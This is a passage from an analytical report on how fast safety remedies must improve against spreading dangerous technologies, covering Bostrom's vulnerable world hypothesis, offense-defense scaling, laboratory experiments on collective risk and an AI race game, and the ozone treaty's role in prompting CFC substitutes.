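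Another reply, *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse is not a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. That is right, since an actor who sets a higher bar for acting alone largely escapes it, but the people most confident in their own judgment seem the least likely to set one. The historical record of mavericks also consists mostly of mistakes that society could survive, so it offers little guidance about mistakes that society could not.

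### How fast remedies must improve

Technologies usually become cheaper and easier to use, so the number of people who could misuse one tends to grow. This section uses simple arithmetic to work out how fast remedies must improve to keep up. The calculation is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the number of capable actors starts at N₀ and doubles every D years. Each actor starts with a yearly chance h₀ of causing a catastrophe, and remedies halve this every T years. After t years, the combined hazard rate is the number of actors multiplied by the risk from each:

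N₀ × 2^(t/D) × h₀ × 2^(−t/T) = N₀h₀ × 2^(t/D − t/T)

If T is less than D, the combined hazard shrinks by a constant proportion each year, and the cumulative risk over all time is finite:

H = N₀h₀ ÷ [0.693 × (1/T − 1/D)]

If T equals D, the combined hazard stays constant, and if T is greater than D, it rises. In both cases, H grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

In a hypothetical case, 10 actors each carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, so the combined hazard starts at 1 percent a year. The number of actors doubles every 10 years.

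| Risk per actor halves every | Combined hazard | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | halves every 10 years | 13% | 13% |
| 8 years | halves every 40 years | 28% | 44% |
| 9 years | halves every 90 years | 34% | 73% |
| 10 years | stays at 1% | 39% | 100% |
| 20 years | doubles every 20 years | 74% | 100% |

In the fourth row, each actor is about a thousand times safer after a century, but there are also about a thousand times as many actors, which roughly cancels the improvement. Remedies that improve only slightly faster than the number of actors grows also provide little protection, as the 73 percent figure shows.

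Slowing the spread of the technology works as well as improving the remedies. If the risk per actor halves every 10 years and the number of actors doubles every 20 years instead of every 10, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens falls from 100 to 25 percent.

The calculation leaves out the limit on the number of actors, which cannot double forever. Once it stops growing, any steady halving of the risk per actor keeps H finite. But 10 actors doubling every decade would take about 300 years to exceed the present world population, and by then a constant hazard of 1 percent a year would have brought the chance of catastrophe to 95 percent. The calculation also leaves out differences between actors. The earliest users of a dangerous technique tend to be well-funded laboratories, while later users may include people who want to do harm, which better safety cabinets do not prevent.

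The formula also treats the risks as independent. If 20 well-meaning actors all rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead stays near 5 percent instead of rising to 64 percent. But shared remedies can also make things worse. If every laboratory uses the same screening software, a single flaw can disable screening at all of them at once. If the chance that this happens and leads to catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent a year, it adds 0.1 to H every century, so H grows without limit however quickly the ordinary risks decline.

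### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A discovery could also suddenly raise the risk per actor. Bostrom illustrates this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

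In this "easy nukes" case, Szilard could not keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. A government might close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason, and one of them would eventually talk. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but not all of them. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not care about being caught, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

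Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

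- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

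Bostrom also considers technologies that let very many people each do a little harm for private gain, even if none of them wants destruction. This happens on a smaller scale when millions of prescribers together make an antibiotic less effective. If civilization would collapse once half the world's population took some action, he suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent of annual income might be enough to tempt that many people to take it.

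Reducing the number of people willing to attack does little to lower the risk from "easy nukes" dangers. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom gives a similar figure, 5 or 10 percent, for the reduction in risk.

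Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance between them. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI systems look for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, he argues that the capacity may have to exist beforehand.

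### Central control and its dangers

Bostrom grants that these powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

Critics think the dangers of such a government are severe enough to defeat its purpose. A government that can stop any attack can also stop any attempt to remove it, and states have carried out many of history's worst mass killings within their own borders. It would have reasons to keep powerful weapons for itself and to suppress research that might weaken its hold on power, including research into remedies. Bostrom shows that a world government of this kind could prevent a catastrophe, but it would also have to remain willing to do so. In the example of the five actors, a single authority avoids the unilateralist's curse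 but still has one person's 16 percent chance of error, which a vote among the five would lower to 3 percent.

Defenders of open societies add that free inquiry finds remedies faster. Suppose Bostrom's urn of inventions holds 10 balls, including a black ball (a disaster) and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half of the time. If many researchers work at once and draw five at a time, the antidote comes before or with the black ball 72 percent of the time. Drawing faster also shortens the wait for the antidote when the black ball comes first.

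This is a fair point against slowing all research, but it assumes that every danger has an antidote and that the antidote works as soon as someone discovers it. People can use a recipe for a pathogen as soon as it is online, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Nobody has an antidote to a nuclear explosion in a city, and an open society where nuclear weapons were easy to make would probably not last long enough to find one.

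There are many options between the Panopticon and no control at all. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine, and that some kinds of biology laboratory could check the backgrounds of their staff. These measures lengthen D in the formula and interfere with far fewer people than a camera around every neck would. He warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers.

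### When more investment favours the defender

The antidote argument also depends on who benefits when attackers and defenders both become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that such growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their clearest case is the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If the two sides search independently and each finds x of the 10 flaws in a program, the attacker can expect to have x × (10 − x)/10 usable flaws.

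| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put in little effort, the attacker finds weaknesses the defender has missed, but when both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all of them first. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defender has to leave gaps along the border unless it has enough troops to hold all of it.

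Their model has one attacker, but it is easy to add more. If the defender finds five of the ten flaws and a single attacker finds one, the attacker can expect 0.5 usable flaws. If 20 independent attackers find one each, they can expect about 4.4 distinct usable flaws between them. If the defender finds all ten, no attacker has a usable flaw, however many attackers there are. The doubling condition therefore does not apply to a complete defence, but a good, incomplete defence becomes much less effective as the number of attackers grows.

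This requires that the defender can cover every point of attack and wins wherever its coverage is complete. The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, whereas real programmers keep adding them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors miss and can't stop every missile. If each attacking missile faces one interceptor that works nine times in ten, 10 missiles produce one hit on average and 100 produce ten, so growth on both sides only helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work, which is unfortunate because these are what people worry about most when they discuss many independent actors.

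Even a technology that ends up favouring defence may go through a dangerous period first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm. It finds that they are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where keeping the peace takes heavy armament and any wars are large.

### Developing the protection first

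If the order in which technologies arrive matters this much, it makes sense to try to change it. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they can still develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed this principle, which is called differential technology development. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

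Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues develop the idea for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). They include safer substitutes as well as technologies that reduce the risks from other technologies. As an example, they point out that governments already favour low-emission technologies, and the same approach could apply to synthetic biology and AI.

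Under the doubling formula, a head start lowers the risk but may not prevent eventual catastrophe. In the 13 percent case, having every remedy five years earlier halves H and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. If T and D are both 10 years, the same head start lowers the hazard rate by about 29 percent, but catastrophe is still certain in the end. Bostrom likewise thinks a head start can gain time but does not solve the problem if destruction keeps a lasting advantage. It is also hard to know in advance which technologies are protective. For example, cheaper ways to make vaccines may also make it cheaper to grow pathogens.

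The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and aided cities under attack, in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. (The Warring States period nevertheless ended with one state, Qin, conquering the rest.)

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offers a more optimistic version of this idea. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his philosophy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to accelerate technology, especially the kinds that help people defend themselves, without giving control to a central authority. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he also proposes legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a global "soft pause" built into industrial hardware. Both are rules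 that would apply to everyone, so even a leading advocate of defensive technology wants some restraint in reserve.

Somebody also has to pay for the protection. Suppose a system for monitoring outbreaks costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of eight countries. The total benefit is 80, but no country gains enough to pay for the system alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. Rivalry makes this harder because a country that cares mainly about its position relative to the others gains no advantage from a system that protects them all equally, and falls behind by whatever it spends. It will pay more readily for protection it can keep to itself, such as security for its own computers or a missile shield that alarms its rival.

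Dourado (2024) is more hopeful in *The political economy of d/acc*, and says that economic history is full of cases in which private parties supplied public goods. Sandbrink and colleagues look to government research budgets, regulation and philanthropy as well as to companies. Paying for protection is at least easier to arrange than a treaty that every state has to sign, because one rich country or foundation can sometimes do it alone. The logic of the unilateralist's curse can even help when there are many possible funders, since only one of them has to decide that a vaccine is worth developing. But if every laboratory has to install a safeguard for itself, an outside funder can offer it free but cannot make them use it, and the laboratories that skip it are probably the careless ones.

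## Laboratory experiments on shared risk and races

The race models assume that competitors work out their best reply to one another. Experimenters can check whether people do this by giving them a small version of the problem and paying them according to the result. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) argue in *Climate Games* that real politics is too messy to show why a country or company acted as it did, whereas the designers of a game know every material incentive the players face. But the players are mostly students and online volunteers, playing for a few tens of euros at most. Their choices can show which incentives encourage restraint, but not how much restraint a company's board or a defence ministry would exercise.

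Most of these experiments simulate climate change. Each player is tempted to let the others pay for protection, but nobody wins a prize for finishing first.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and nobody got this money back. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

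| Risk of loss if the fund falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected savings per student if nobody pays | Overall chance of losing the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | 45% |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | 45% |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | 10% |

If all six players pay an equal share, each keeps €20 for certain. At 90 percent risk, that is far more than the €4 each can expect if nobody pays, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. At 50 percent, the two choices are worth the same on average, and at 10 percent, paying leaves players worse off on average, so failing in those versions was not unreasonable.

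The last column multiplies the share of groups that failed by the risk they then faced. These results suggest that a technical remedy that lowered the risk from 90 to 50 percent would not have made the savings any safer, because so many more groups would have missed the target. Lowering the risk to 10 percent would have made the savings much safer, even though no group would have reached the target.

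Each version had only ten groups, so the exact match at 45 percent is partly luck, and none of the groups received such a device. But the pattern resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' race model.

### Not knowing where the danger starts

Milinski's students knew exactly how much protection they needed, which competitors in a real race seldom know. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost a further sum, which the experimenters called a catastrophe.

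In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, a spinning wheel determined the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both, after the students bought their chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average pledges, group total | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
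|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the students didn't know the threshold, they pledged slightly more but bought about half as much. Most of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought fewer than 100 chips, which made catastrophe certain. Only four groups bought enough to have any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was at most 20 percent.

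Cooperation collapses because uncertainty about the threshold reduces what a buyer gains from one extra chip. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1, while the ten members together get back €2. The purchase benefits the group but not the buyer, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect, because the last chip still saves its buyer €15 on average.

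Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. If it could lie anywhere in a range of 20 chips, an extra chip would return €0.80 to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. In a range of 10 chips it would return €1.55. Cooperation should therefore become possible once the range is narrow enough, and their model puts the dividing line at 15.8 chips. The results for 500 students, in ten groups for each range, fit this well:

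| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. (The results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so these are probably the same groups and not a fresh replication.)

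These experiments offer some support for optimism about technology, because measuring more precisely where the danger starts led competitors to restrain themselves without anyone enforcing a rule. But the benefit appeared only when little uncertainty remained. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 did not save anyone, while narrowing it by another ten made a large difference. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate science will become that precise in time, because early warning signals of a tipping point may fail or arrive when little can be done. Where the uncertainty is large, they recommend penalties such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of an agreement.

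Developers of advanced AI presumably also face too much uncertainty about the threshold to sustain cooperation. They disagree about whether there is a level of capability at which people would lose control, let alone what that level is. But even an uncertain threshold may encourage some cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

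*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another collective-risk game, in which groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication did not change the behaviour of real free riders, which is a serious limitation where everyone's safety depends on everyone's restraint. In the fixed-threshold game of 2012, both failures happened because one student in ten bought far fewer chips than promised.

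### A two-player AI race

Unlike these games, the one Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* rewards a player for getting ahead. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player's company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. An Unsafe move also earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and if they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player whose company had gone further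 won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 percent version had a 30 percent chance of losing everything after a win.

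This design gives players a strong incentive to take a little risk. Two players who always choose Safe over nine rounds tie and get 59 units each. A player who makes just one Unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race, and in the 90 percent version can expect about 99 units after allowing for the possible setback. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 units in that version and 27 in the 60 percent version. In the 10 percent version, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

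Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, the rates were 56.4 and 55.8 percent, practically the same. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

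The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after noticing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that control for other factors. Players in the 10 percent version also took part months later, and about 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

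The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests failed, so the patterns it found are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, enough to raise an even chance to about 70 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, which would look like copying. For players whose own last move was Safe, the detailed regression multiplies the odds by 1.9. The preregistered type of model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a comparable figure of 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

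The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

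The rules could also produce such an effect even if players did not fear losing. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round without risk. A real company that is far behind, however, can still have a serious accident.

The most important difference between this experiment and the races in the models is that the risk was private. A reckless player endangered only their own winnings, and a setback to the winner did not affect the loser. A shared hazard would give a selfish player more reason to choose Unsafe, but some people might be more careful if they could hurt somebody else, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger. Milinski's game has a shared hazard but does not involve a race.

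The experiment shows that many people take large risks with their own earnings when a rival can overtake them. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, more than half of all moves were Unsafe, although two careful players would have done far better than two reckless ones.

Private risk may also explain why players offset so little of the benefit of better safety by taking more risk. A winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player faced a setback risk of about 51 percent in the 90 percent version, 33 percent in the 60 percent version and 6 percent in the 10 percent version. Players took somewhat more risk in the safest version, but far too little to cancel the improvement. In Milinski's game, lowering the risk from 90 to 50 percent brought no benefit. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but we would expect this contrast if people guard their own safety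 more carefully than everybody's.

If players copy their rivals, restraint can spread as well as recklessness. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also hold back only while they expect each other to. In the experiment, however, both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which AI companies cannot do.

### Whether the prospect of a remedy weakens restraint

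Unlike the experiments described so far, which only change how dangerous the situation is, research on solar geoengineering gives players a technical way out. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It would be cheap compared with cutting emissions and would leave the greenhouse gases in place, which makes it a technological fix in Weinberg's sense.

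Many experts worry that the prospect of geoengineering will lead people to cut emissions less, an effect they usually call moral hazard. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* says the effect is more accurately called crowding out, but describes it as "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use the technology as another excuse for doing too little. That conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment, and the effect has been surprisingly hard to find in the laboratory.

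Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play 15 rounds, in new groups of three each round. Each student had 100 tokens and could spend some of them on mitigation, which reduced the damage for everyone in the group. From the sixth round, some students could also use a free but imperfect geoengineering technology after seeing how much mitigation their group had paid for. The highest level of geoengineering that any member chose applied to all three, and both too much and too little were harmful.

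In the first five rounds, both groups of students spent about 48 tokens on mitigation. In the remaining rounds, students without the technology spent 32.6 on average, while those with it spent 41.0, about 26 percent more (p = 0.029). So the prospect of a fix slowed the usual decline in cooperation. However, the rules changed halfway through only for the students who got the technology. Contributions in such games often recover after an interruption, so the interruption may account for part of the difference.

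Cherry and colleagues suggest that students paid for mitigation because they feared how the others would use geoengineering. Their fear was justified, since groups used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them, and the member who preferred the highest level was responsible in four out of five cases. A group that had done more mitigation needed less geoengineering and had less to fear from that member.

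A follow-up experiment made the technology itself dangerous. In Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, groups of four had 200 tokens between them and needed to spend 100 to prevent all damage. If they fell short, any member could use a free technology that would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them all. The players knew in advance whether its chance of success was 90, 50, 30 or 10 percent.

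When the technology is 90 percent likely to succeed, relying on it is the better plan. When the four players start with equal shares, each can expect to keep 45 of their 50 tokens if nobody pays for mitigation, compared with 25 if they share the full cost. Theory predicts that group spending on mitigation will fall from 40 tokens to zero. At 30 or 10 percent, it predicts no change, because nobody should want to use the technology. But the players spent significantly more on mitigation with the technology available than without it, except when it was 90 percent likely to succeed.

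The restraint in that exception seems to come from the threat that somebody might use solar geoengineering, which is a frightening remedy. Remedies in other races, such as better brakes, reactor containment or a method for detecting deception in an AI system, do not frighten anyone in this way. They are closer to the nearly safe version of the experiment, which produced no evidence that a remedy makes people more careful.

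The experiments also leave out the people critics worry about most. No student profited from coal or could lobby the others to rely on geoengineering. No one won a prize for spending less than the rest, as a firm in a race might by cutting safety. The results are evidence against the idea that people automatically relax when they hear of a technical fix, but we can infer little from them about companies that profit from delay.

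*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which one player in each group, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to mitigation. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would stop contributing, so they withheld the technology even though everyone would have been better off with it. According to Cherry and colleagues, geoengineering in this game could fail but could not do harm, so fear of side effects does not explain the policymakers' caution.

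The remedy went unused here for a different reason than in the race models. The technology did not slow its user or give any rival an advantage, but policymakers still refused it because they were mistaken about how others would react. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back safety results, but anyone who withholds a remedy for fear of risk compensation should have better evidence than these policymakers had.

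## Ozone, clean energy and aviation: remedies that followed rules and prices

The policymakers in the last experiment left a useful remedy unused, but whole industries have adopted remedies while their firms kept competing. Optimists often cite the repair of the ozone layer, the steep fall in the price of solar power and the safety of air travel. Engineers supplied the remedy in each case. Knowing why they looked for it, and why rival firms also adopted it, helps in judging whether innovation would have been enough without restraint.

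### Ozone: the substitutes came after the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone there absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. With less of it, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts everywhere, no matter who had sold the CFCs.

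The economist Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, traces what happened next:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977–78 | The United States bans CFCs in aerosol sprays |
| 1985 | Scientists report severe ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole" |
| 1987 | The Montreal Protocol requires a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 |
| 1988 | Scientists establish that CFCs cause the hole |
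| 1989–90 | Patents and papers on CFC substitutes show a clear increase |
| 1990 and 1992 | Amendments turn the cut into a complete ban |

The aerosol ban was easy because pump-action sprays already existed and cost little. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, where giving them up completely would require new compounds. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but wound the work down around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

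Many people believe substitutes were ready before the negotiations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch, and in 2002 *The New York Times* gave the same explanation for the treaty's success. If they were right, the treaty confirmed what companies were about to do anyway.

Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the candidates, and the numbers were not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group.

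A second method compares the substitutes with a mix of other molecules, weighted to match the substitutes' earlier history. It gives smaller increases, about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The United States also tightened legal controls on many hazardous air pollutants in 1990, which may have affected research on the comparison group.

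Dugoua finds that patents rose gradually after the treaty, so earlier discoveries that companies had kept secret probably don't explain the increase. Companies would probably have patented those in a burst as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase well either, because patents rose about as much for molecules not used in consumer products.

The story about ready substitutes is partly true, though. Chemists had known of most of the molecules for decades, but they didn't know how toxic the molecules were, how they behaved in a refrigerator or how to make or use them on an industrial scale. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, and some of that fall needed little invention because companies could make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less.

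The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban trade with them in products made with the chemicals. A manufacturer that paid for a substitute therefore had less reason to fear that a foreign competitor would undercut it by using CFCs.

Economic theory predicts that countries sign environmental treaties only when cooperation is cheap, which would mean that the treaties achieve little. Dugoua argues that the ozone treaty achieved more because its first target was modest enough for governments to accept but strict enough to make companies do research. That research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so governments could agree to a complete ban a few years later.

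Some countries would probably have restricted CFCs without a treaty, particularly after scientists explained the ozone hole. But their record from 1974 to 1987 suggests they would have made the cheap cuts first. In a 2009 simulation of a world without controls, the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. They assumed CFC production would grow by 3 percent a year, so their result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It is fairly well established that the treaty led to substitutes sooner, but nobody knows how many years sooner.

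### A slow recovery and a new danger

The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2022 UN assessment, the latest published in full, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, while NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s.

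The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to reveal much about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the large hole to unusual weather and quotes an estimate that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

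The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, and ozone over Antarctica will take about ninety years from that warning to recover. The delay was tolerable because the damage was reversible. The same sequence of warning, treaty and invention would have been too slow for a danger that became irreversible within ten years.

The remedy also created a new hazard. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments therefore agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs too. The UN's scientific panel expects this to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to Meteorological Technology International's *ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. The estimate excludes HFC-23, one of the most potent HFCs.

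Scientists measure more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports imply. In November 2026 the parties to the treaty responded by encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily. They failed to agree on new arrangements for monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade, but they approved $695 million to help developing countries comply over the next three years.

Another problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5 percent to leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this use has grown instead. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings that use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about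 3.6 percent now escapes. Together, these figures imply about 19 times the emissions that the 2000 level of use would have caused at the assumed leakage rate. If this continues, the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions could take about seven years longer.

### Energy: why innovation can keep improving the dirty technology

The CFC makers did little research on substitutes while CFCs remained profitable, and a well-known economic model suggests that we should expect this. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous (2012) ask whether inventors will improve clean or dirty technology if governments leave them alone.

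Inventors in the model work on whichever technology promises more profit. The less advanced technology makes the more expensive product, and that higher price rewards anyone who improves it, which favours clean technology when it is behind. But the more advanced technology has the larger market, and inventors who improve it start with a better machine. If users can easily switch between clean and dirty products, these two advantages outweigh the higher price.

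If research is equally likely to succeed in either field, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly:

(A_c ÷ A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, ε measures how easily users switch between them, and α, which reflects the importance of machines in production, is one-third in the paper's simulations. With ε = 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research is only about 40 percent as profitable as dirty research, so inventors improve the dirty technology. Once dirty technology is four times as productive, clean research is only about 16 percent as profitable, and inventors have even less incentive to work on the remedy.

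Simon's account of scarcity is a special case of this model, since a rising oil price can lead inventors to work on clean technology without any policy. But the atmosphere may become dangerous long before coal becomes scarce.

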